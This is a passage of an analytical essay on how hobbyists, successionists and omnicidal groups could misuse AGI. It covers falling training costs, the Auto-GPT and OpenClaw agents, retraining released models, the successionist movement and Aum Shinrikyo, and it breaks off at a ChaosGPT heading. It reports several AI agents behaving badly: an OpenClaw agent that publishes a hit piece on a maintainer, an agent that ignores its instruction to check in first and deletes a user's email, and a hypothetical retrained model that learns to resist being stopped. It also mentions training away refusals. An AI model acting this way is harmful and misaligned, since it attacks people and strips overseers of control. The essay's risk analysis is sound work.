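### What $100 of training buys

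In October 2025 Karpathy released nanochat, a kit for making a small chatbot from start to finish. It has about 8,000 lines of code, according to Willison (2025). The user rents a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips for about $24 an hour and runs a script. Four hours of training costs about $100 and produces a model that can more or less hold a conversation. Twelve hours produces one slightly better than GPT-2, which OpenAI built in 2019.

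The $100 model performs poorly. It scored 31.5% on a multiple-choice exam where guessing would get 25%, and it solved under 8% of a set of primary-school maths problems even after training on similar problems. The guide to the code, *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), compares a GPT-2-level model to a kindergartener.

The cost of training a model as capable as GPT-2 has fallen a long way. OpenAI trained the original on 32 of Google's chips for a week, which cost about $43,000 at $8 per chip per hour. By the end of January 2026, Karpathy could beat its score in three hours for $73. He called this a 600-fold reduction over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year (quoted in Willison, 2026). By early March it took two hours and $48. Most of that last saving came from switching to a dataset that Nvidia had prepared, so the hobbyists relied on a very rich company's work.

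All these runs used rented data-centre chips. One enthusiast tried the same thing on a home graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory, and the resulting model, *nanochat d24 base champion*, reached about 59% of GPT-2's score.

Karpathy estimates that his GPT-2-level model took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. Templar's Covenant-72B took about 12,000 times as many, and xAI's Grok 4 took about 12 million times as many.

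### How long until a hobbyist could afford it

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of AI ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. If the cost of a training run falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to drop from C dollars to B dollars is

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r) years.

Suppose the first AGI costs $1 billion to train and a keen hobbyist can spend $10,000. The cost then has to fall by a factor of 100,000, which takes 10.5 years at the slow rate and 2.8 years at the fast one.

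The history of GPT-2 suggests even slower rates. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, cites two analysts who each found that the computing needed to match GPT-2 had fallen only about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. Karpathy's figure of 2.5 is higher partly because it measures the fall in dollar cost, which also reflects better chips.

| Yearly fall in cost | Where the rate comes from | From $1 billion to $1 million | From $1 billion to $10,000 |
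|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65-fold | GPT-2, computing only (METR) | 13.8 years | 23.0 years |
| 2.5-fold | GPT-2, price in dollars (Karpathy) | 7.5 years | 12.6 years |
| 3-fold | Low estimate (Barnett) | 6.3 years | 10.5 years |
| 60-fold | High estimate (Barnett) | 1.7 years | 2.8 years |

Even the GPT-2 figures are disputed. Karpathy puts the total fall in cost at 600-fold, while one of METR's two analysts puts it at about 75-fold. Since these estimates differ by a factor of eight for a small model with a public record, forecasts for AGI deserve little weight.

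GPT-2 may also be a poor guide because it is so small. Improvements like the transformer, which mainly help large models, would make costs fall faster at the frontier than in Karpathy's competition. But costs should then fall more slowly as the training run shrinks towards a size a hobbyist can afford.

The arithmetic leaves out several other things:

- **Chip prices.** If computing per dollar keeps doubling every two years, the 10.5 years shrink to 8. But demand can also keep prices up. Karpathy was paying about $3 per chip per hour in October 2025 and still paying it the following spring.
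- **Data.** nanochat uses text that other people have collected and given away. Leading companies also pay experts for answers and build practice tasks, and they have less reason to share those.
- **Failed experiments.** METR studied a related contest in which 36 people set 77 records and cut the time to train a small model from 45 minutes to 1.43, on the same hardware, in under two years. The record shows only the ideas that worked. A hobbyist can skip the failures if someone publishes the final recipe, but otherwise has to pay for his own.
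- **Expertise.** This may matter less than one would think. Of the 31-fold speed-up in that contest, METR attributes about 21-fold to ideas of shallow or moderate depth, such as adopting a newly released software library.
- **Whether the trend lasts.** The 60-fold rate can't last a decade. If it did, a run the size of Grok 4's would end up needing under a billion operations, which a phone can do in a fraction of a second. It would only have to last three years, though, to reach the hobbyist.

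In Yudkowsky's scenario, hobbyists get AGI within about two years of the first developer. At the fastest rate of cost decline in the table, a $1 billion training run would still cost about $280,000 by then. A small start-up or a rich enthusiast could afford that, but training from scratch on a typical hobbyist's budget looks at least several years further off, and more probably a decade or two.

### Auto-GPT

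Toran Bruce Richards did not train anything. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, he uploaded a program called Auto-GPT that let the model work on its own. Richards ran a small company in Edinburgh that tried to find uses for video-game techniques outside games, according to Fortune (2023). Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, his company's guide to the program, describes it as stringing together the model's "thoughts" to pursue whatever goal the user sets. It works as a loop:

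1. The user types in a goal.
2. The program sends GPT-4 the goal, a list of available commands (such as searching the web or saving a file), and a record of what has happened so far.
3. GPT-4 replies with a plan and a command.
4. The program carries out the command and adds the result to the record.
5. The program goes back to step 2, and continues until GPT-4 reports that it has finished.

Within weeks, other developers were making their own versions of the idea, and somebody soon gave a copy of Auto-GPT the goal of destroying humanity. By June 2026, nearly 185,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked Auto-GPT and about 46,000 had made copies to work on, according to Brevis Research's *AutoGPT*. Bookmarking takes almost no effort, so these numbers are better evidence of curiosity than of use.

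People who did try it often found that it lost track of its task. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that are easy for a person but take several steps, such as finding how many patients enrolled in a particular acne trial, according to a US government website. People answered 92% of the questions correctly, compared with 15% for GPT-4 with plug-ins.

*Eliza* (2025), a paper about a later agent program, reports Auto-GPT's scores. Auto-GPT answered 15% of the easiest questions, 0.6% of the middle group and none of the hardest. GPT-4 scored 10%, 2% and zero in the same table. Auto-GPT's loop therefore helped a little with short tasks and not at all with long ones. Its lower score in the middle group is probably a difference of two questions, which is little evidence that the loop made the model worse.

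A likely reason for the failures is that mistakes add up. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a ten-step task without a mistake only 35% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 90%. Agents can sometimes notice and correct mistakes, so their success depends less strictly on getting every step right, but this compounding explains why a modest improvement in the model can turn a useless agent into a useful one.

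*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that an agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 64.8% of a public set of 165 GAIA questions. The same agent program scored 49.7% with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and a quite different program scored 50.3% with GPT-4.1. The choice of model therefore mattered much more than the choice of program, at least in this comparison. A hobbyist's mediocre agent can start working two years later, with no further work on the program, because a company has released a better model.

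### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the best-documented hobbyist agent of 2026, began in much the same way. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025. Users give it orders through a messaging app, and it can read their email, open their files, run commands on their computers and remember earlier conversations. They choose which model it uses, and some Chinese developers have adapted it for DeepSeek's models. By early March it had about 247,000 bookmarks on GitHub, more than Auto-GPT had collected in three years. Steinberger announced in February that he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation would look after the project.

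OpenClaw's developer designed it to run on one person's home computer, for that person alone. *ASTELD* (2026) cites checks from late March 2026 that found about 500,000 copies reachable from the internet. Attackers could have used known flaws to run their own commands on more than 15,000 of them. The program had become open to strangers on this scale within four months, because some users chose to expose it and others made mistakes in the settings.

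Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, studied security problems reported by users and developers. They used two language models to filter more than 25,000 Reddit posts, then read the candidates themselves. They kept 162 posts about real security concerns and added 180 problem reports from OpenClaw's GitHub page. In these they found 521 weaknesses of 59 types, many involving leaks of private data or poor control over who could use the agent. One Reddit user described an exposed control panel, a disabled sandbox, passwords stored as plain text and inadequate logs.

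The researchers did not check whether each weakness was exploitable, and we can't estimate from complaints what share of users are careless. More encouragingly, the GitHub reports show that outsiders examine a popular hobby project, and 137 of the 180 reports were already closed when Akhond and colleagues collected them. But nobody examines each user's installation in this way.

### Starting from a released model

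OpenClaw's users rent or download a model that someone else paid to train. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100 chips unmonitored. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so they could probably hold such a model. Eight newer B200 chips could too, and together they rent for about $50 an hour. Smaller models need much less memory. In November 2026 Willison wrote about using Qwen 3.8, a model with 27 billion parameters, on a laptop.

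If a company released an AGI of that size, anyone with $50 could use it for an hour on the day it came out, without waiting ten years for training to become cheap. Hobbyists could not do everything that its developer could, because a company with 100,000 chips can run thousands of copies at once and a hobbyist may be able to afford only one. But the cost of running the model would restrict hobbyists much less than the cost of training one. Nobody could reliably confirm afterwards that people had deleted their copies.

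A user could also make the model more dangerous than it was on release. The easiest way is to train away its refusals, as people already do with open-weight models, though this doesn't make it more capable.

Adding new abilities is harder. Someone with a good set of security exercises might be able to restore some of the hacking skill that Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro. But most of the model's skill came from the extra training Moonshot gave K3. That training took a company's chips and staff, and a hobbyist could not repeat it for general intelligence.

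The user can also change what the model is trying to do, and the original developer's good intentions do little to prevent this. Even a perfectly aligned AGI could not stop people from retraining a copy of it, because a stored copy is a file of parameters that does nothing until someone runs it. A hobbyist who wants his copy to stop giving up on long tasks might reward it whenever it finishes one. It may then learn to get around anything that would interrupt it, including his own attempts to stop it. The developer's safety tests would not have found this, because they were run on the model before he retrained it.

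Altering a released model probably adds little to its raw ability, but can easily make it less safe. Barnett's definition of a "catastrophically dangerous" model accounts for this by including any model that someone could modify to cause catastrophic harm, or use to help build one that would.

### AI that helps with the research

In March 2026 Karpathy had AI agents look for improvements to nanochat's training code. Over two days they found about 20, which cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026). By 14 March the record was 1.65 hours, according to RepoPilot. At the hourly computing price Karpathy usually uses, that is about $40.

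METR found four records in the related contest that credited an AI agent alongside a person. None involved a deep new idea, although recent records by people were not much deeper. One agent noticed that the program had been silently ignoring a setting, which human contributors had missed for months. METR does not know how much the agents cost to run, how often they failed or how closely people directed them. All four records predate the models of late 2026.

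Some of these tricks will be useless for large models. But Moonshot and Z.ai later used Muon, a training method invented by humans in the contest, to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Work on a tiny model can therefore be useful for frontier models, and if agents learn to invent methods like Muon, a hobbyist could use those agents to do so without being an expert.

This is why Barnett worries especially about the release of a model that can do AI research. People could find better training methods just by running it, and a law that restricted human researchers would do little to stop them. For someone working alone, such a model would replace the colleagues he can't afford to hire. He would still be behind the leading companies, but he would reach their earlier position sooner.

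### An agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, turned it down. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice, as Willison (2026) reports. The agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and called him selfish, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*.

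The agent's owner later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the owner's explanation in a follow-up post, which is in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The owner had thought of the project as "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could improve scientific software. The owner had told the agent to find bugs, set its own reminders and write a blog, and then mostly left it alone. When it asked how to answer a comment, the owner usually told it to answer for itself. After the attack on Shambaugh, the owner told it to act more professionally and left it running for another six days.

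The agent's settings included a page in plain English describing its personality. The page called the agent a "scientific programming God", told it not to back down when it was right, and allowed it to rewrite the page. It did not tell the agent to attack anybody. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the page was, because people usually have to work hard to get a commercial model to misbehave.

The owner took two precautions, neither of which protected Shambaugh. The agent ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, so it could not leak the owner's personal data. The owner also switched between models from different companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing, which made it harder for anyone else to notice a problem.

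All this depends on an anonymous account that nobody can check. Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post on its own, a 20% chance that its owner told it to or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. The harm was also minor compared with what an unsafe AGI could do. But if the agent did write the post on its own, its owner caused the harm by not paying attention.

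### Why carelessness is the likely fault

Better-informed people make similar mistakes. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, tried OpenClaw on a small practice inbox for several weeks before giving it her real one. She had told the agent to check with her before acting, but the real inbox was so big that it stopped following that instruction and began deleting her email. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), she said she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. She called it a "rookie mistake" and said the practice runs had made her overconfident, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

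Yue knew about misalignment and had tested the agent, which is more than most hobbyists would do. But she worked alone, with no colleague whose job was to ask what would happen with a much larger inbox. Companies can employ someone to ask such questions, though they often ignore that person, if Devin Kim's account of xAI is accurate.

Good tests are expensive too. Running the Claude Opus 4 agent once through 165 GAIA questions cost $666, about 14 times the price of training nanochat to match GPT-2. GAIA measures only whether an agent is useful. A hobbyist would have to pay for more tests to find out whether the agent would lie, leak data or resist being switched off, and pay for them again after changing the model.

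The law gives a hobbyist less reason to be careful than it gives a company. California could sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in because it knew who was responsible and where to find them. Shambaugh could only ask the agent's anonymous owner to switch it off. He had a few clues about the owner's identity but didn't publish them because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. An individual can be liable for defamation or damage, but somebody has to identify him first, and he could never pay for a catastrophe. The people who write the software also have some protection, since Auto-GPT and OpenClaw both use the MIT licence, which disclaims liability.

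Hobbyists have less reason than companies to hurry, because they have no investors. Nothing suggests that Karpathy, Richards, Steinberger or Yue wanted to hurt anyone, though all four talk about their work in public, and someone planning an attack would keep quiet. Torres's guess that accidents will outnumber attacks still seems especially plausible for a group this large with so little supervision.

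A hobbyist might be more careful if he knew he was dealing with an AGI, but he might not know. Whoever owned MJ Rathbun already regularly switched between different companies' models, and could have installed a much more capable one by changing a line in the settings, while keeping the same personality page and five-word replies.

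## The Worthy Successor symposium and people who want AI to replace humanity

In September 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on the "worthy successor", an AI so much better than humans that we would want it to replace us. Many of his guests would accept AGI ending humanity as long as something better took over, whereas nearly all the hobbyists, companies and officials who might build AGI carelessly would be horrified by that outcome.

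Sigal Samuel, who had to promise to name only the main speakers, describes the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The guests included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape US policy on AI. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it for now. He thought that if AI could carry the flame further, and have experiences better than any we can imagine, we should let it. The audience applauded loudly.

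Brad Carson, a former congressman, objected that people could choose a future in which "AI is just a tool for us". Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

Over drinks afterwards, the guests described different hopes. Some were transhumanists, who hope to improve human bodies and minds with technology and eventually copy their minds into computers. A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with people and then direct its own evolution, although he expected only a select group of humans to survive. A researcher from a major AI company said that "on the cosmic level" he was "okay with" no humans surviving, reasoning that the human spirit would live on in AI systems because they learn from human writing.

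Merging with AI may do little to keep humans from being replaced. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that for about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a grandmaster working with a program could beat the program alone. Now the grandmaster adds nothing. Alexander expects any advantage of human-AI hybrids to be similarly brief.

### From Moravec to Musk

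The roboticist Hans Moravec was writing about machines replacing humanity in the 1980s. According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, he thought that our genes had "finally outsmarted themselves" by producing machines that would take over from us, and he welcomed a future that belonged to "the children of our minds". *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, quotes another passage in which Moravec says he is less alarmed than most people because he considers the machines "ourselves in more potent form".

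The best-known dispute over this idea took place at Elon Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015, when Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. "Well, yes, I am pro-human," Musk replied. Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that the physicist Max Tegmark later recalled Page arguing that digital life was "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Both accounts come from people other than Page, so it is hard to know exactly what he believes or whether he still believes it.

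According to *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), Musk first became interested in AI as a way of opposing Page. But on 5 October 2026 he wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces the post and a reply from the AI critic Gary Marcus, who took it to mean that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. That is a natural reading, but Musk didn't say whether humans should still exist afterwards.

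Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, has been much more explicit. He has called succession to AI "inevitable", accepted that machines may "displace us from existence", and said that "we should not resist". In a Wall Street Journal essay that Landymore describes, Sutton was more conditional. He thought it would be OK for humans to disappear if they really were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could".

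### Effective accelerationism

The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022, posting under the name Beff Jezos. He calls it a "meta-religion" based on faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. Its followers want AI developed as fast as possible. Verdon has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning bodies and brains. Alexander quotes a stronger statement from an e/acc website: "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure".

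Verdon presents this as physics. He argues that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at capturing free energy and turning it into entropy. He cites a real result, the Crooks fluctuation theorem. Roughly, a process that produces entropy ΔS is e^(ΔS/k) times as likely as its exact reverse, where k is Boltzmann's constant. This is why eggs break but never reassemble. The theorem gives no reason to think that machines will outlast people, and if physics guaranteed that outcome, nobody would need a movement to bring it about. It also gives no reason to think that a likely future is a good one, since destructive processes such as forest fires are also very effective at turning free energy into entropy.

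The movement has wealthy supporters. Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. But many people who use the label just want faster progress and fewer rules. Andreessen argues for speed because he thinks AI will save human lives, which suggests he doesn't want humans gone.

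### A successor that deserves the future

Faggella's view is the most demanding kind of successionism, because he would hand the future only to an AI that was good enough. The best case for it goes roughly like this:

1. The world matters morally because some beings in it have experiences.
2. Nothing suggests that only brains made of cells can have them.
3. An AI could therefore matter as much as a person, and perhaps far more.
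4. Humans will not stay as they are for a million years anyway, so something will succeed us.
5. It would be better to choose a successor with richer experiences than to insist on one that looks like us.

Many people who reject the conclusion would accept most of the argument's steps. Samuel agrees that humans have always been changing, but she rejects the idea that value can be measured from a cosmic vantage point. In her view, things are always valuable to someone, and humans are valuable to humans.

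Even if AIs had better lives than ours, that would be a reason to create them, but it would take a further argument to show that they should replace us. In the optimistic story Alexander tells, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, and nobody kills the ordinary humans, who mostly stay on Earth or die out of their own accord.

Alexander could accept AIs as successors if they were conscious, were many distinct individuals instead of one enormous mind, and cared about something like art, science and philosophy. He doubts we would get this by default. Consciousness might come with only a few kinds of information processing, and music may be an accident of how human brains work, so an AI trained hard for one goal might have neither.

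Even if an AI met every condition, Alexander would still object to its taking over by force. He imagines a fleet of conscious aliens, more advanced than we are and with hopes and dreams, on its way to kill us. He guesses that even Page would want to fight them off, and doesn't think this would be bigotry, any more than it was racist for Native Americans to resist English colonists. He argues that people have a right to their lives, and that a species that ignored this right would not be as superior as it thought.

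Kulveit adds that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to replace humanity are force and trickery. He thinks humans could become much wiser before making such an irreversible decision.

### Any more capable successor

Some successionists would not require the AI to pass a test. Their best argument is that we are poor judges of minds greater than our own. Alexander remarks that a caveman could not understand *Ulysses*, and a caveman who required all future art to make sense to him would have ruled out most of what we admire. If an AI is to humans what humans are to rodents, as Faggella hopes, we may be about as bad at judging it as rodents are at judging us.

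Sutton also compares AIs to children. He asks whether parents would want a button that turned a child off if it did the wrong thing. Parents guide their children for a while and then let them become their own people.

But children start out with the same kind of brain as their parents, including the same capacity for affection and shame, and parents have thousands of generations of evidence about how children tend to turn out. AI has no such track record, and it won't have those capacities unless somebody builds them in, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Adult children also face limits on what they may do, and parents who let a son choose his own career would still call the police if he tried to kill his sister.

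The standard reply to the wider argument is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns the galaxy into paperclips. In Alexander's version it isn't conscious, makes no art, and does science only to make more paperclips. It would be far more capable than humanity, so anyone who thinks its victory would be a loss believes that something other than capability matters, and still has to ask whether the successor deserves the future. The caveman argument can't answer this objection, because the objection is that nobody would be there to have values we failed to understand.

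Some people who say they would welcome any successor probably assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be conscious and good. They may be right, but they would need to argue for it.

### Replacement as inevitable

A person can also think resistance is pointless without looking forward to the result. Teslo quotes an employee of a big AI company who expects a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he could see no other option and thought it was better than everybody dying.

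The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, make the competitive case most clearly. Kulveit quotes their view that the only real choice is whether to "hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to start it. They were writing about an economy run by machines, but the same reasoning applies to AI that would cause human extinction. If ten laboratories can build something and nine refuse, the tenth will still build it, so each refusal only removes a builder who might have been careful.

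This is a fair description of the problem facing one laboratory, and the same problem makes people worry about later builders. But governments might still be able to stop all ten, just as Argentina and Brazil held back from building nuclear weapons. A laboratory that believes the prediction will also not support an agreement to stop, which makes the prediction more likely to come true.

Even if AI were bound to replace us, that would be a weak reason for carelessness. We might still delay it by years, just as doctors treat patients who will eventually die, and a successor that remembers us fondly would be very different from one that makes paperclips. Kulveit is suspicious of anybody who claims to know where history is heading because, he says, every genocidal ideology has claimed to know this.

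People often combine these views or switch between them. Sutton has said both that succession is inevitable and that it would be OK if it made the universe better. Kulveit complains that successionists defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had shown that the form we are likely to get is good.

### Why the idea appeals to people who build AI

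Kulveit is mainly interested in why successionism spreads, whether or not it is true. He starts from the discomfort of building something that might kill everyone. Most people who work on advanced AI know the basic argument that it is dangerous, and most people think of themselves as good. They may be sad that machines will make their own talents obsolete, and find extinction too dreadful to think about for long. They want to be on the winning side, and they have grown up believing that technology makes life better.

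A story that removes all this discomfort has a good chance of catching on. If AI is humanity's rightful heir, the builder is a hero on the right side of history, and the future will be wonderful. Kulveit thinks the story spreads without anyone having designed it for this purpose. People recombine old ideas, such as concern for animals, guilt about the environment and faith in progress, and they repeat the combinations that make them feel better. He expects the pressure to believe the story to be strongest among those who work closest to AGI. AI systems may add to this pressure, since chatbots that claim to be conscious can persuade users to care about them.

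He admits that successionism is only one way to relieve the discomfort, and a less common one. Builders can also tell themselves that the risk is low, or that it is better for good people to build AGI first.

A commenter on the essay objected that it is bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. Kulveit accepted that he could have used several examples, and said he had similar concerns about the spread of ideas about doom. The criticism is fair, because explaining why a belief is comforting does not show that it is false, and Kulveit puts his counter-arguments in an appendix.

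Kulveit's theory also has a problem with timing. Moravec was cheerful about replacement decades before AGI looked close, when there was much less to feel guilty about. Perhaps people who like the idea of machine minds are more likely to go into AI. That would explain the AI researchers at Faggella's symposium just as well as Kulveit's theory does, and nobody seems to have tested one explanation against the other. Kulveit's theory is most convincing about people who come to favor replacement late, after years of working on something they used to fear.

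### What a successionist would build

A builder who took Faggella's conditions seriously would have a lot of work to do. Alexander thinks it is the same kind of work as making an AI that we could trust to decide humanity's fate. One difference is that an ordinary developer can at least check whether an AI follows instructions, but there is no agreed test for whether it is conscious. A clever AI could pass any test that relied on its own testimony, whether or not it was conscious. Kulveit notes that some versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights.

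Even a successful attempt to build a worthy successor would be a problem, because the successor must at some point become free of human control. Its builder would have to give up the off switch that other developers keep in case they have made a mistake. If the successor then replaced humanity as planned, it would not count as misaligned, because it would be doing what its builder intended.

How careful such a builder would be depends on whether he could build later instead. Suppose he values a future run by humans at 1, a worthy successor at 100 and an unconscious machine at 0. If he had to choose between never building an AI and building one today with a 10% chance of being worthy, he would build it, because its expected value is 10. Any chance above 1% would be enough. But if 20 years of research could raise the chance to 50%, he would do much better to wait. A permanent ban on AGI, or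 a rival about to release something worse, might therefore lead a builder who would otherwise have waited to act recklessly.

Someone who would welcome any capable successor has no reason to wait. The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives an idea of how much difference this makes. Suppose that every team values an AI takeover at d instead of 0, because it partly approves of the successor. When nobody knows any team's capability, cutting corners helps a team as much as before, but the added chance of disaster costs it only (1 − d) times as much. The safety level becomes

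s = μ(1 − d)/(en),

with n teams, enmity e and importance of skill μ, as before. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, teams that value a takeover at 0.25 no longer choose complete safety but accept a 25% chance of one, and teams that value it at 1 take no precautions. Mild approval is enough to do damage, which makes the cheerful researcher on the balcony more worrying than he sounds.

A fatalist is just as careless for a different reason. He may hate the idea of an AI takeover but think precautions can't prevent it. Devin Kim's former boss at xAI reasoned this way, if Kim's account is accurate.

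### How many there are

Nobody has surveyed AI researchers on whether they want humanity to be replaced. Samuel says successionism is not a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a critic of Silicon Valley who knows many of the people involved, told the Wall Street Journal that few people hold it, "but they happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". Teslo doesn't think it is common in San Francisco, though she has overheard people say that everyone could disappear if something better took our place. David Shapiro, a writer who used to believe in replacement, describes a "growing, but still small, chorus" in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026).

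Samuel's evidence comes mainly from a meeting whose attendees Faggella invited, so it doesn't show how common the belief is elsewhere. The others are giving impressions, but three people with different sympathies all say the group is small.

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label leaves out a much larger group, who want biological humans to give way to transformed versions of themselves. Peter Thiel, the technology investor, seems to belong to this group. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, describes a New York Times columnist asking him whether the human race should survive. Thiel hesitated at length before saying "Yes", then explained that he wanted people to be able to change their whole bodies, hearts and minds. Torres regards such a transformation as another form of extinction. But someone who hopes to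 live forever in a computer has good reason to fear an AI that would kill them first, so they would approach building AI quite differently from Sutton's followers.

Supporters of "handover" differ from successionists because they want humanity to survive, with a benevolent AI directing its future. Most of them would insist on a thoroughly aligned AI before handing over anything. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Connor Williams, 2026) cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of people in AI safety support handover. Amodei has denied that he or Anthropic supports it.

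### Whether any could act

No developer has announced that it is building AGI to replace humanity. Verdon's company is the closest thing to an AGI project founded by a successionist, but it makes computer hardware. In 2023 Sutton joined Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's small AGI start-up, which has far less computing power than the leading developers. Faggella interviews people on his podcast, The Trajectory, about which posthuman minds deserve to steer the future.

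Page and Musk have far more power. Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin together hold most of the votes at Google's parent company, but Page gave up his executive role in 2019, and Google DeepMind has one of the better safety grades in the industry. Musk controls xAI, but its poor safety record began well before his bootloader post and has simpler explanations.

An unknown employee may be the more likely danger. A researcher who thinks human extinction is fine cannot choose a big company's goals, but he might run a safety test less thoroughly, or copy a model's weights for somebody who would let it run without human control. If a company had already published an AGI, he could download it instead of stealing it, then train it to stop obeying people.

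Yoshua Bengio has said that people like Page and Sutton are "playing dice with humanity's future" and that this should be a crime. When Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) asked what he would outlaw, he named efforts to build AIs that could overpower us and have "their own self-interest by design". Such a law would still allow Sutton to give lectures, but it might apply to a company that openly set out to build our successor. If a company built the same AI by neglecting safety, and its staff kept their hopes for a successor private, prosecutors would struggle to prove that the AI's self-interest was "by design".

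## Aum Shinrikyo, ChaosGPT and people who want to kill everyone

Omnicidal actors want to kill everyone. Unlike successionists, who want something better to take humanity's place, they don't care whether anything does. Few of those on record have had more than a manifesto. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented group with apocalyptic aims that also had money, laboratories and trained scientists.

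### A sect with its own chemists

Shoko Asahara, a nearly blind yoga teacher, opened a small school in Tokyo in 1984 and within a few years turned it into a religion, Aum Shinrikyo. By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 followers in Japan and claimed some 30,000 more in Russia. Over a thousand had handed their property to the sect and moved into its compounds. Aum ran computer shops and sold its followers Asahara's used bathwater. Estimates of its assets range from a few hundred million dollars to about a billion.

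Aum Shinrikyo recruited at good universities. Hideo Murai, who had studied astrophysics, ran its scientific work. Masami Tsuchiya, a chemist, made nerve agents, and Seiichi Endo, a former graduate student in biology, was in charge of biological weapons.

Asahara mixed Buddhism and Hinduism with Nostradamus and the Book of Revelation. He taught that killing people could help them by sending their souls to a better rebirth. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) says he came to believe that Aum had to set off the coming apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. Aum members murdered a lawyer who opposed the sect, along with his wife and baby son, about three months before the election in which the sect failed to win seats in parliament. The paper's claim that the sect turned to violence after that defeat is therefore slightly too simple.

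From 1990 Aum tried several times to spread disease and toxins in and around Tokyo, apparently without killing anyone. In June 1994 it killed eight people by releasing sarin in Matsumoto, where judges were about to rule on a land dispute involving the sect. On 20 March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway, killing 13 and injuring thousands. Asahara had an apocalyptic motive for the subway attack, but he also expected the police to raid his compounds within days and hoped to throw them into confusion.

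### Why Aum's weapons programmes fell short

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the main study of these programmes, *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), for the Washington think tank CNAS. According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, his team interviewed key Aum members at length, including some on death row. Prisoners have a reason to blame their leader, which may have biased their accounts, but nobody disputes that the biological programme failed.

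Many of Aum's problems came from bad management. Asahara promoted people for their devotion, and he kept Endo in charge despite repeated failures. Followers who thought Asahara was a living saint had little reason to tell him that a plan was not working. Only a small circle knew about the weapons, so the scientists could not ask outsiders, or even most other members, to check their work. Aum also took on too many projects, trying to get chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and a machine for causing earthquakes. Asahara wanted results quickly, and his chemists rushed to make the sarin for the subway attack.

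These failures are only partly reassuring. Aum's chemists eventually produced a weapon that killed people, and a police investigation stopped them before they could improve it. The police had been slow to act, partly because Aum was a registered religion.

A group as rich as Aum could now buy a lot of computing power. At the price implied by the draft treaty's limit, a billion dollars would buy about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips, within the range that Barnett gives for training a frontier model. But those chips would use as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes, and the group would need to hire people who knew how to use them. Copying a released AGI would be much easier. The AGI could also supply some of the expertise that Asahara's favourites lacked, though a leader who ignores bad news from his scientists may also ignore it from an AGI.

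### ChaosGPT

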